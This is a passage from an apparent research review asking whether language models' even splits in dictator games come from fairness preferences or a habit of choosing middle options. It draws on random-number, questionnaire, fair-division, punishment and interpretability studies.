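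Ansari tested open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. Most came as both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model made from it. Ansari ran the tuned models in two formats, one where they replied freely and one where the reply already began with "Answer:". Ansari then excluded models that rarely gave a bare number, which left 16 base conditions and 33 conditions from 17 tuned models.

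### The favourites in each range

The next table shows which number was most often the top choice in each range, and in how many conditions it came first.

| Range | Exact middle | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 (30 of 33) | 3 (13 of 16) |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 7 (28 of 33) | 7 (11 of 16) |
| 1 to 20 | 10.5 | 14 (12 of 33) | 15 (5 of 16) |
| 1 to 30 | 15.5 | 17 (14 of 33) | 17 (6 of 16) |
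| 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 42 (13 of 33) | 50 (4 of 16) |

Only the first row looks like a default to the centre, and it has another explanation. Tuned models almost never answer with either end of the range, and without 1 and 5, 3 is the only odd number left. In the longer ranges, most favourites are away from the exact middle. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite after 42 was 73, which came first in six conditions.

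Some of the favourites are near the middle of the range. Between 1 and 30, 13 of the 15 tuned models that Ansari compared with their base versions had a favourite from 14 to 17. But the even splits in dictator games are often exact, and a loose attraction to the middle would produce gifts of 47 or 53 as often as 50.

Tuned models also avoid round numbers. For picks between 1 and 30, the numbers 10 and 20 together received 6% of the probability they would have had if every number were equally likely. For picks between 1 and 100, the same measure for multiples of 10 was zero to two decimal places. Because the models avoided 50 along with other round numbers such as 20 and 80, it is hard to tell whether they avoided it for being in the middle.

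To separate the two effects, Ansari left out the ends of the range and all multiples of 5, then ranked the remaining number nearest the middle against the others. A rank at the 50th percentile would mean that this number was neither favoured nor avoided.

| Range | Near-middle number | Percentile in tuned models | Percentile in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 6 | 67th | 83rd |
| 1 to 20 | 11 | 57th | 71st |
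| 1 to 30 | 16 | 55th | 66th |
| 1 to 100 | 51 | 41st | 61st |

Base models lean slightly towards the middle in every range. Tuned models lean towards it less, and in the 1 to 100 range they slightly avoid it. These results are median ranks, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would give the middle number. A tuned model may give its favourite number nearly all the probability, leaving almost none for the number ranked second.

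### How instruction tuning changes the answers

When picking a number between 1 and 30, the base version of OLMo 2 7B gave its most likely choice, 19, a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for each number in an even spread. Ansari measured each model's distance from an even spread as the share of probability that would have to move to make it even. This share was larger after tuning in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models. The smallest rise was from 14.5% to 26.0%, in SmolLM2 1.7B, and the largest was from 13.5% to 96.6%, in Gemma 3 4B, whose tuned version answered 17 with a probability of 99.96%.

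Base models already chose the ends of the range only 30% to 60% as often as other numbers, and after tuning they almost never chose them. Models avoided round numbers only after tuning; base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict. Tuning did not give the models a common favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five.

Two more studies found that tuning narrows the answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, reported that tuned models produce too many 7s. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that OLMo 2's answers moved further from the requested distribution at each of the three training stages after the base model. They also asked GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 100, and 78% of its answers were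 42. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

Because of this narrowing, a tuned model can give the same answer each time a prompt is repeated without having a strong reason for it. In dictator games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in all 300 of its answers at some of Polachek and colleagues' stakes. Gemma 3 4B would answer 17 about as reliably when asked to pick a number, though it has no reason to care about 17, so Claude's consistency doesn't by itself establish a firm commitment to equal shares.

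### Languages and visible reasoning

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) used sampling to cover more languages and some larger models. The study prompted six models for a random number in Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. It used three ranges and six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination, or 75,600 in total. The models included Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

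The models usually favoured 3 or 4 between 1 and 5, 5 or 7 between 1 and 10, and 37, 47 or 73 between 1 and 100. Their favourites sometimes changed with the language of the prompt. Between 1 and 5, Gemini favoured 1 in Japanese. Between 1 and 10, DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian. A model that calculated the midpoint should give the same number in every language, so these changes suggest that the models learned their favourites from text.

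Coronado-Blázquez attributes the 3s to "central tendency bias", people's tendency to choose options that seem average. That explanation fits the shortest range, but when the range was 1 to 100, most of the models' answers were above 50. The study also cites an informal online survey of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. If the survey is right, tuned models avoid round numbers much as people do when they try to sound random.

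DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in about 10% of cases it proposed a central number there. When choosing between 1 and 100, it usually proposed 50 or 67 and immediately rejected it. The written reasoning is only a rough guide to how the model chose, because its final answer often differed from the number it had settled on in the reasoning.

### Choosing between 15 and 17

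Obvious answers are more acceptable when a request for a number leaves out the word "random". Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, gave three Qwen3 models requests such as "Give me a number between 1 and 30". Two versions of Qwen3 4B each gave 17 a probability of about 80%. Qwen3 8B gave 15 a probability of 53% and 17 a probability of 47%. Half of 30 is 15, so about half the time the larger model would give the answer that a habit of halving would produce.

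Small changes in wording also mattered. In one set of 18 prompts, Qwen3 4B favoured 17 in all but two. In a later set of 12, most of them longer and more formal, it completed nine answers, five of them 15 and one of them 17. None of these prompts mentioned randomness, so the difference must come from something else in the wording.

Leaving out the word "random" doesn't always produce central answers either. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) prints four replies from Llama 3.3 70B when prompted to pick a number between 1 and 100, and all four are 53. A version of the model retrained to give more varied answers wrote that 50 was too obvious, although the prompt didn't require an unpredictable number. Models may treat any request to pick a number as a guessing game.

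Huang and Liu also tried to find out how Qwen3 4B chooses a number. They identified a single neuron, one of the model's many small units, and raised its activity just before the answer. With one prompt, this increased the probability of 15 from 40% to 51% and changed the answer from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with 1, so the effect had to last until the model chose the second digit. They traced it to stored results that the model reuses as it writes. Restoring the original values in two layers removed about 68% of the shift from 7 towards 5.

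The experiment explains part of how an artificial change travels through the model, but not why the model prefers 17. Huang and Liu chose that prompt because 15 and 17 were nearly tied, and the same increase didn't change the favourite in any of the 17 other prompts. They also swapped the neuron's activity under an ordinary request with its activity under a request for equal probabilities. On average, this barely moved the answers towards those the other request produced.

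The neuron doesn't seem to represent the middle of the range either, because a neuron that pulled answers towards the centre should have produced 20s for the range 1 to 40. Setting its activity to zero shifted the balance from 17 towards 15 in all 12 prompts asking for a number from 1 to 30, but from 15 towards 17 in all 12 prompts asking for one from 1 to 40. In new wordings of the 1 to 40 prompt, this raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%.

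### What the missing 50s rule out

A bias toward the number 50 can't explain even splits, because tuned models almost never choose it when they can pick any number from 1 to 100. Their random number choices don't seem to match their choices about money in other ways either. Tuned Gemma 3 models almost never picked the lowest number allowed, but a larger Gemma 3 offered zero every time in Cook and colleagues' dictator game.

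Models can still default to the centre when they divide money. The number 50 is a poor answer to a request for a random number because it looks deliberate, but that doesn't matter when dividing $100, and 50 is easy to justify there. A model could be inclined towards 50 in both tasks and suppress it only when asked for a random number. Results from base models are consistent with this. When they picked between 1 and 100, 50 was the top choice in more conditions than any other number, though in only 4 of 16.

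Number prompts also test only one of the habits that lead to an even split, which is picking the middle of the permitted range. They contain no sum to halve and nobody to share it with, so a model that always halves an endowment, or always shares evenly, could still answer 42 or 73. Control questions about dividing things when no other person is involved would be closer to the dictator game.

The answer format may also matter. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number between 0 and 1, its answers centred on 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for an even spread. It stayed fairly close to the middle on this scale, but strongly preferred 42 on a 1-to-100 scale. Cook and colleagues used a 0-to-1 scale for offers, so a pull towards the middle could be stronger in their format than Ansari's whole-number results suggest, though they didn't test GPT-4o.

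### Scoring the dictator game in the same way

Ansari's method would work well on dictator games where the answer is a single whole number. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* already have this form, including one in which the recipient gets only 25 cents for each dollar given. A researcher could score every gift from 0 to 100 at several multipliers and compare the whole distributions.

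The full distribution of answers would reveal payoff sensitivity too slight to change the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives 50 with a probability of 97%, both in the ordinary game and when the experimenter multiplies gifts by 4. With the multiplier, a gift of 20 equalises payoffs, and its probability rises from 0.1% to 2%. Ten runs would include no 20s about four times out of five, and the model would then look like a midpoint agent. The full distribution would show that the multiplier had some effect. If the probability of 20 rose while that of other low gifts did not, the change would point towards equal payoffs rather than a general drop in giving.

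The distribution would also show whether an average gift came from one peak or several. Running the base version of each model would show whether a peak at 50 existed before instruction tuning. A peak that stayed at 50 at every multiplier would still be consistent with any of the habits that lead a model to give half.

Researchers have used parts of this method on social games. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) gave GPT-4o dictator games in which the recipient got half a token or two tokens for each token given. It took the 20 most likely first output tokens and averaged them, weighted by probability, which hides the shape of the distribution. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) kept the probabilities separate and, like Ansari, counted a one-digit answer only if the model stopped after it. Nobody seems to have published full distributions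 for gifts at several multipliers.

The method relies on token probabilities, and few or none are available for closed models. The models in the three main number-choice studies also all date from 2025 or earlier. Another limit is that the method measures an answer given without any reasoning first. Ansari had to switch off Qwen3's reasoning, because otherwise the chance that its reply began with a bare number was practically zero. Finding the equal-payoff transfer takes some arithmetic, so researchers would still need to sample reasoned answers.

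## Middle options on questionnaires

Unlike number prompts, questionnaires about social preferences involve another person, but many also have a middle option that a model could choose by default. On one widely available questionnaire, a model that always chose the middle option would be classed as "prosocial".

### The slider and its midpoint

Social value orientation is the weight someone gives to another person's payoff relative to their own. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a measure of it called the slider. In each of six items, the respondent allocates points between themselves and another person by choosing a point on a line between two fixed allocations. The version for language models offers nine options per item. In one item, they range from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the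 other person.

To score the answers, the researcher averages the points for each person over the six items, subtracts 50 from both averages and converts the result to an angle:

angle = arctan((mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50))

A higher angle means more concern for the other person. Someone who always maximises their own points scores between −7.8 and 7.8 degrees, while someone who always makes the payoffs as equal as possible scores 37.5. Murphy and colleagues classify scores below −12.04 as competitive, from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, and above 57.15 as altruistic.

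A midpoint agent would choose the fifth option every time:

| Item | First option (self, other) | Last option (self, other) | Fifth option (self, other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 93, 33 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 68, 93 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 68, 58 |
| 5 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 93, 68 |
| Mean | | | 80.3, 62.8 |

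The agent's angle is arctan(12.83 / 30.33), or 22.9 degrees. With the exact centres of the original lines, which average 80 for the agent and 62.5 for the other person, it is 22.6 degrees. The agent counts as prosocial in both cases, but by less than half a degree. If it chose 81 and 69 instead of 75 and 75 in the first item, its angle would fall to 20.7 degrees and it would count as an individualist.

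The label is odd because this agent has no preference among the four types. Murphy and colleagues took one ideal allocation for each type and drew a line between every pair, so the centre of each line is halfway between two types. The slider's consistency check wouldn't flag the agent, because it only detects self-contradictory rankings, and being indifferent among all four types is consistent. A respondent who chose at random would also average about 23 degrees, though individual scores would vary widely.

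The angle is more informative than the label. A strict equaliser scores almost 15 degrees higher than the midpoint agent, because the middle (fifth) option is the most equal one only in the first item. A model that scores 37 degrees is therefore not simply choosing the middle.

Murphy and colleagues also wrote nine optional items to separate inequality aversion from a desire to maximise the total. All nine offer an equal split, but it is at the exact centre in only three. Their index runs from 0 for perfect inequality aversion to 1 for maximising the total. With distances measured as fractions of each line, an agent that always picks the midpoint scores about 0.32, so it would count as averse to inequality here too.

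Researchers have given the slider to language models since at least *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports mostly prosocial tendencies, but an agent that always chose the midpoint would get the same label.

### Eight models on the slider

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (October 2026) gave the six main items to eight models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*: GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. They switched off reasoning and calculated the scores from the probabilities of each model's first token. This excluded models whose token probabilities are unavailable. They tested no Claude models.

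One prompt cast the model as a participant choosing the option it preferred, and another cast it as an expert predicting what a participant would choose. Scores tended to be higher with the expert prompt, which moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in their usual order. Saponara and colleagues take this sensitivity as a sign that the scores don't reflect stable preferences. But the two prompts set different tasks, and a selfish respondent could correctly predict that most people are generous.

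All the models' mean scores fell between 8 and 37 degrees, a range set by the most common human scores. The midpoint agent's score of 23 is almost exactly in the middle. The paper doesn't report how often each model chose the fifth option, so a mean near 23 could come from middle choices, random choices or a mixture of generous and selfish ones.

### Why reversing the options misses the middle

Saponara and colleagues also reversed the order of the nine options, which left the fifth in place. An agent that always chose the middle option would therefore score 22.9 degrees in both orders and look perfectly robust, so the test can't detect a preference for the middle, however strong.

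Reversing the order of the options can reveal a habit of choosing those near the start or end of a list. A model that always answered "1" would score 30.5 degrees in the usual order, which is prosocial, and 14.7 in the reversed order, which is individualistic. Scores in the study tended to fall after the reversal, which is consistent with a mild preference for early options, though GPT-5.4's rose.

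Moving the middle pair of payoffs to the top of the list would be a better test. A model that always picked the fifth position would then choose a different allocation. A model that picked the middle payoffs would still choose the same pair, but removing a few options from one end of the payoff range would change which payoffs were in the middle.

### Slider scores and play

If slider scores measured a real preference, they should help predict what a model does in a game. Saponara and colleagues used the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to take 75% of a growing pot and leave the rest to the other player. The game has up to six turns. If nobody takes the money, the players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other.

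The models' own slider scores showed no relationship with how long they let the game continue. But when the researchers showed a model one person's slider answers and told it to act accordingly, higher scores generally made it more willing to pass. The models could apparently act on a preference that someone described to them.

Eight models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Even among the 100 people Murphy and colleagues tested, the correlation between slider scores and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma was only 0.24. Three of the models also did badly on a comprehension test of the centipede game, so their moves may be weak evidence of what they would prefer if they understood it.

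*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, which shares two authors with the slider study, provides similar evidence. It used the slider as one of 15 tests of preferences and compared the results with choices in three games about shared resources and risks. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict those choices, but preferences estimated from one game had some predictive value in the others. This suggests that the tests are at least part of the problem. A default to the centre could contribute, because there is no reason to expect a score that depends on the layout of the options to predict choices in the games.

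### The middle of a rating scale

Many surveys ask people to rate their agreement from 1 to 5 or their trust from 0 to 10. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them answer a 68-item workplace survey as those employees. The models included GPT-5.4 Mini and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Every model chose the midpoint at least as often as people did, and most chose it clearly more often. People chose an answer at one end of the scale 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

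The scoring method can create some middle answers. Fourteen of the systems were "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing an answer. By default, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė took the probability-weighted average and rounded it, so a model that split its probability equally between 1 and 5 would count as having answered 3. Averaged over respondents, the original probabilities were much closer to the human answers than the rounded scores were. Rounding can't explain GPT-5.4 Mini's results, because that model wrote its answers as text.

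A model may also choose the middle because it has little information about the person it is imitating. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents said how much risk they would take with their savings. Those based on demographic details alone clustered more around the middle than those also based on survey answers. Guessing near the middle is sensible when a model has little information, because the guess can never be very far wrong.

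Models also tend to choose neutral answers when they are speaking for themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models directly which of two values they preferred and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models chose one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A reluctance to take sides could also lead to middle answers on a scale, although these two options are not midpoints. It is a less natural explanation for even splits of money, because giving away $50 out of $100 is a substantial gift, not a way to avoid taking a position.

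### A synthetic respondent with no opinions

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) included a midpoint agent in their analysis. They compared language models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The questions were about subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. They had each model answer every question 20 times and used its most common answer.

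The measure of agreement between a person and a model divides the gap between their answers by the number of options and subtracts the result from 1. On a five-point scale, answers of 2 and 3 score 0.8, while answers of 1 and 5 score 0.2. The alignment score is the average over all the questions that every model answered.

| Model | Alignment score | Questions with the same answer every time | Refused or invalid answers |
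|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 73% | 20.8% |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 66% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 77% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 52% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 28% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 15% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 49% | 12.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 0.584 | 36% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 54% | 4.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 0.581 | 32% | 9.5% |

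Wightman and colleagues found that models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or less religious, and more with Swedes than with Bulgarians. But some groups may choose extreme answers more often, which would lower their agreement with any model that favours the middle. To check this, the researchers calculated alignment scores for a synthetic respondent that always answered at the exact centre of the scale.

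The synthetic respondent had no opinions, but it still agreed more with some groups than with others. These differences didn't match the main pattern, so Wightman and colleagues concluded that extreme answers could explain the results for some groups but not the overall findings.

The researchers also checked whether each model agreed less with people who gave more extreme answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large clearly did, and the paper's appendix lists these two as favouring the middle, but the main text lists Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7. Random answers would produce the same pattern, but they are an unlikely explanation for Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, which repeated their answers more consistently than most of the other models.

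Claude Sonnet 4.5 is on neither list, although it gave away exactly half at several stakes in Polachek and colleagues' dictator game. This is slight evidence that even splits and middle answers on opinion scales are separate habits. Nobody seems to have tested the same models on both to check this.

The three models that the paper links to middle answers also have the three highest alignment scores. The scoring method may be part of the reason, because an answer at the centre can be off by at most half the scale. If people's answers were spread evenly over the options, a respondent that always chose the centre would score about 0.75, slightly more than any of the ten models. Real answers are not spread evenly, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Wightman and colleagues report how the synthetic respondent's score differs between groups but not its overall level. They warn that the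 absolute scores mean little and base their conclusions on the differences between groups.

Anyone who uses such a score to judge a model's values also needs the midpoint agent's score to tell whether 0.745 reflects shared opinions or cautious answers. Calculating it requires only the scale and the human answers, which are already public for the European survey.

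## Fairness tasks without a midpoint

A respondent that always picks the middle can look prosocial on a questionnaire, but picking the middle doesn't settle who should get a piano and who should get a car. Researchers have given language models several tasks like this, asking them to decide who gets which item, whether to punish someone, or who should do the next job. The equal outcome isn't at the centre of a scale, so a model has to work it out or recognise it among the options. Some models are much better at recognising an equal outcome than at working one out.

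### Equal, envy-free and efficient

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to share out items that couldn't be divided. The models could also throw items away. In one problem, Person 1 values item A at 45 points, B at 20 and C at 35, while Person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25.

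| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Thrown away | Value to each | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | B | 35, 35 | Equitable |
| A | B | C | 45, 40 | Envy-free |
| A and C | B | Nothing | 80, 40 | Efficient |

An allocation is *equitable* if everyone values their own share equally, or as close to equally as the items allow. It is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's share, and *efficient* if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the first row, Person 1 envies Person 2, because A is worth 45 to Person 1. In the third row, Person 2 envies Person 1, because Person 2 values their own share at 40 and Person 1's at 60.

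Both people do better in the second row than under the equal allocation in the first, so a model that rejects the equal allocation may still care about equality to some degree.

### Producing an equal outcome

Most of the problems came from a questionnaire that Herreiner and Puppe published in 2007, with human answers for comparison. Hosseini and Khanna gave each problem to each model 100 times and asked for the fairest allocation. Across the ten original problems, people chose an equitable allocation in 30.7% of answers and the models in 6.5% to 8.5%. The equitable allocations the models chose were usually also envy-free.

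One of these problems is a better test because making the shares equal wastes nothing. It has three people, three items and 5 units of money. One way of giving each person an item produces shares worth 45, 40 and 45, and giving all the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. The table shows how often each group found this solution, and how often the models did when explicitly told to make everyone value their share equally.

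| Respondent | Asked for the fairest allocation | Told to equalise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 7% |

When another problem added money that could be split evenly, most models defaulted to the centre again. Two people both valued one item at 60 and another at 40, and the model had 50 units of money to share between them. If each person gets one item, equal payoffs require 15 units for the person with the better item and 35 for the other, which leaves both with 75. Three of the four models, all except GPT-4o, split the money equally, which leaves the two people with 85 and 65. The problem separates an equal division of the money from an equal outcome, much as multiplying the gift does in the dictator game.

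### Recognising one on a menu

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of four or five allocations and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal option in more than 60% of answers to each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in more than 70% of answers to every problem except the money problem. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it.

The contrast is sharpest in a problem with four items and three people. GPT-4o produced the equal allocation once in 100 attempts when it had to devise one itself, and Claude never did. When they chose from the menu, both picked it more than 80% of the time. The menu listed who got which items but not what the shares were worth, so the models still had to do some addition. But they had only four allocations to check, out of the 256 possible ways to give each item to one person or throw it away.

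The equal allocation in that problem gives everyone 45 points, while another available option gives them 48, 60 and 52. GPT-4o and Claude called the equal allocation fairest even though everyone would have been better off with the other one. About a third of the people in the original questionnaire had also proposed the equal allocation.

Another menu offered only unequal allocations, with gaps of 20 to 72 points between the best-off and worst-off person. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap in 89% of answers and Claude in 73%, while Gemini chose the largest in 93%. The paper lists the options from smallest gap to largest. If the models saw them in that order, a habit of choosing the first or last option could explain part of the result.

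### Arithmetic or values

The simplest explanation for the missing equal outcomes is that the models couldn't find them. Even when told to equalise, GPT-4o succeeded in only 3% to 37% of its answers, depending on the problem, and no other model exceeded 12% on any of the four problems. When told to maximise the total value instead, Claude succeeded at least 85% of the time.

Maximising the total is easier because the model can consider the items one at a time and give each to whoever values it most. An equal outcome depends on how all the items are allocated, so the right choice for one item may change as others are assigned. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models' explanations described handing out items one by one to people who valued them highly. That method often leads to envy-free allocations or a high total, but rarely to equal payoffs.

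Difficulty with arithmetic isn't the whole explanation, though. In the money problem, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 37% when the researchers told it to equalise, so many of its earlier failures probably came from pursuing a goal other than equality. Difficulty with arithmetic also doesn't readily explain why Gemini and Llama avoided equal options on the menu, unless they couldn't add up the values there either.

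The models' choices also depended on the word "fairest". When the researchers asked instead for the "most desirable" allocation, or just "an allocation", the models mostly maximised the total. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also leaned towards the larger total in the two-option dictator games described earlier. The models seem to take "fair" to mean equal, but they don't seem to pursue equality whenever they divide something.

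### Newer models judging their own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure, and had to say whether its share was acceptable or it wanted to swap with another pirate. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had answered the same questions.

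Most models accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did, and less often accepted allocations that fell short of that standard. For the same types of allocation, GPT-5.6 Terra's acceptance rate fell from 33% when it saw only its own share of the treasure to 19% when it saw everyone's, while people's rose from 80% to 86%.

The researchers could analyse written reasoning from three of the models: DeepSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Phi 4. When the prompt showed only a model's own share, the model usually checked whether that share was worth at least a quarter of the total. This check applies the rule of equal shares only as a minimum. A pirate who gets half of the treasure passes, so the check doesn't limit inequality in that pirate's favour.

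The swaps give little sign that the models dislike being ahead. Every model in the main comparison took a swap that benefited both sides more than 80% of the time when one was available. Most never accepted a swap that made them worse off and another pirate better off, though a substantial share of people did.

Han and colleagues didn't test equitability or ask the models to divide anything. Their results therefore can't show whether newer models are better at producing equal outcomes, although better arithmetic should help.

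### Punishing a one-point difference

A preference for equality is much easier to recognise when the only possible answers are to punish or accept. In an experiment in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an observer with 10 points watched one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15:15 to 20:10. The observer could pay between 0 and 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, without changing the recipient's.

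The researchers compared 1,017 people with the same number of simulated participants for each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. People punished more often as the division became less equal and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rates jumped when the division changed from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high and roughly flat up to 20:10.

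A habit of picking the middle can't explain that jump between 15:15 and 16:14. There is no middle option between punishing and accepting, and the habit gives no reason to treat the two divisions differently. The models must have distinguished the equal division from the unequal one. A gap of ten points had about the same effect as a gap of two, so they seem to have responded to whether a division was equal rather than to how unequal it was.

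The punishments also did nothing to make the two players more equal:

| Division | Gap if the observer accepts | Gap if the observer punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 15:15 | 0 | 15 |
| 16:14 | 2 | 14 |
| 17:13 | 4 | 13 |
| 18:12 | 6 | 12 |
| 19:11 | 8 | 11 |
| 20:10 | 10 | 10 |

An observer who wanted to narrow this gap would never punish. The observer's own payoff doesn't explain the jump either. The observer starts 5 points behind the divider at 15:15 and 6 behind at 16:14, so a dislike of being behind should raise punishment only slightly. The models' behaviour looks more like enforcing the rule "share evenly". Since 15 is half of 30, the experiment can't show whether the rule concerns equal shares or equal payoffs.

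The models also responded less to the cost of punishing than people did. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to it than DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishment was more expensive. Someone who weighed fairness against money would punish less as the price rose, so this is further evidence that the models applied a rule with little regard to consequences.

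The procedure may have made the rule look stricter than it is, because the models in the main experiment had to rate their emotions before deciding. Liu and colleagues found that these ratings increased punishment, even for slightly unequal divisions, and made the models less sensitive to cost. The four models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Shorter answers and less equal allocations

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 20 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, assigned a long series of tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. Each task counted as a work opportunity for the model that received it. Restricting the allocating models' reasoning made their allocations less equal, which is the opposite of what would be expected if equality were a quick default.

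The researchers measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A score of 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks. If six of the 12 recipients shared all the tasks equally and the others got none, the score would be 0.5.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.59 when it could explain its choices at any length and 0.45 when it was limited to one sentence. That is roughly the difference between seven recipients sharing all the work and five or six sharing it. With the shorter answers, the group also completed more tasks for the same cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 showed similar changes.

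This counts against a general pull towards equality, but not against a habit of halving sums of money. Halving $100 is easy and takes one step. In the task game, no single assignment is equal, so to divide the work equally a model has to spread it over many rounds while seeing only the three most recent ones. The quick answer there is to pick whoever seems most capable.

Difficulty is a weaker explanation for inequality here than it was for the indivisible items. Choosing recipients at random gave a score of 0.82, higher than any of the models, whose scores ranged from 0.42 for GPT-5 to 0.64 for Kimi K2. Every model was also more efficient than random assignment, so the models were favouring recipients who produced more for their cost. This lowered their scores more than their poor ability to choose at random did. When the researchers added a threat of penalties for inequality to the prompt,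 Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.49 to 0.72, so it could spread the work more evenly than it had.

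## Internal features behind giving

Researchers can look inside an open-weight model for whatever produces an even split. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* does this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The study found internal features that move the model's gifts between nothing and half. Some of these features relate to sharing and equality, but others relate to halves and middles, so the study doesn't settle whether Llama's even splits come from a preference for equality or a default to the centre. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on a newer model.

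### A generous model still gives half

The neutral prompt described the model as "a decision maker" and had it choose how much of $100 to give another player. Two other versions used "a generous decision maker" and "a selfish decision maker". The researchers ran each prompt once, took the ten most likely first tokens of the answer and averaged those that were valid gifts, weighted by their probability. Llama's average gift was 46.4% under the neutral prompt, 49.1% under the generous one and 22.1% under the selfish one.

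The word "generous" therefore raised the average by less than three points and didn't take it past half. For this model, generosity in the dictator game seems to stop at an even split, though a generous person might well give $60 or $80.

The averages may also combine two separate answers, giving nothing and giving half. *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) ran 1,000 dictator games with the same model and kept the 571 in which the model worked out both players' final amounts correctly. The model gave nothing in 35% of these games and half in the other 65%. An earlier study of ten models, *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024), found the same two peaks in most of them. If Llama was also choosing between $0 and $50 here, its averages imply that the probability that it gave half was 93% under the neutral prompt, 98% under the generous one and 44%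 under the selfish one. The persona would then affect how often the model shares, but not how much it gives when it does.

### Breaking an internal state into features

As Llama processes a prompt, each of its 32 layers passes a list of 4,096 numbers to the next. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model represents far more concepts than the list has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them.

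A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list in a more readable form. It has a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and is trained to rebuild the original list from only a few of them at a time. If the training works, many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. One might be active mainly when a text involves apologies, and another when it involves halves.

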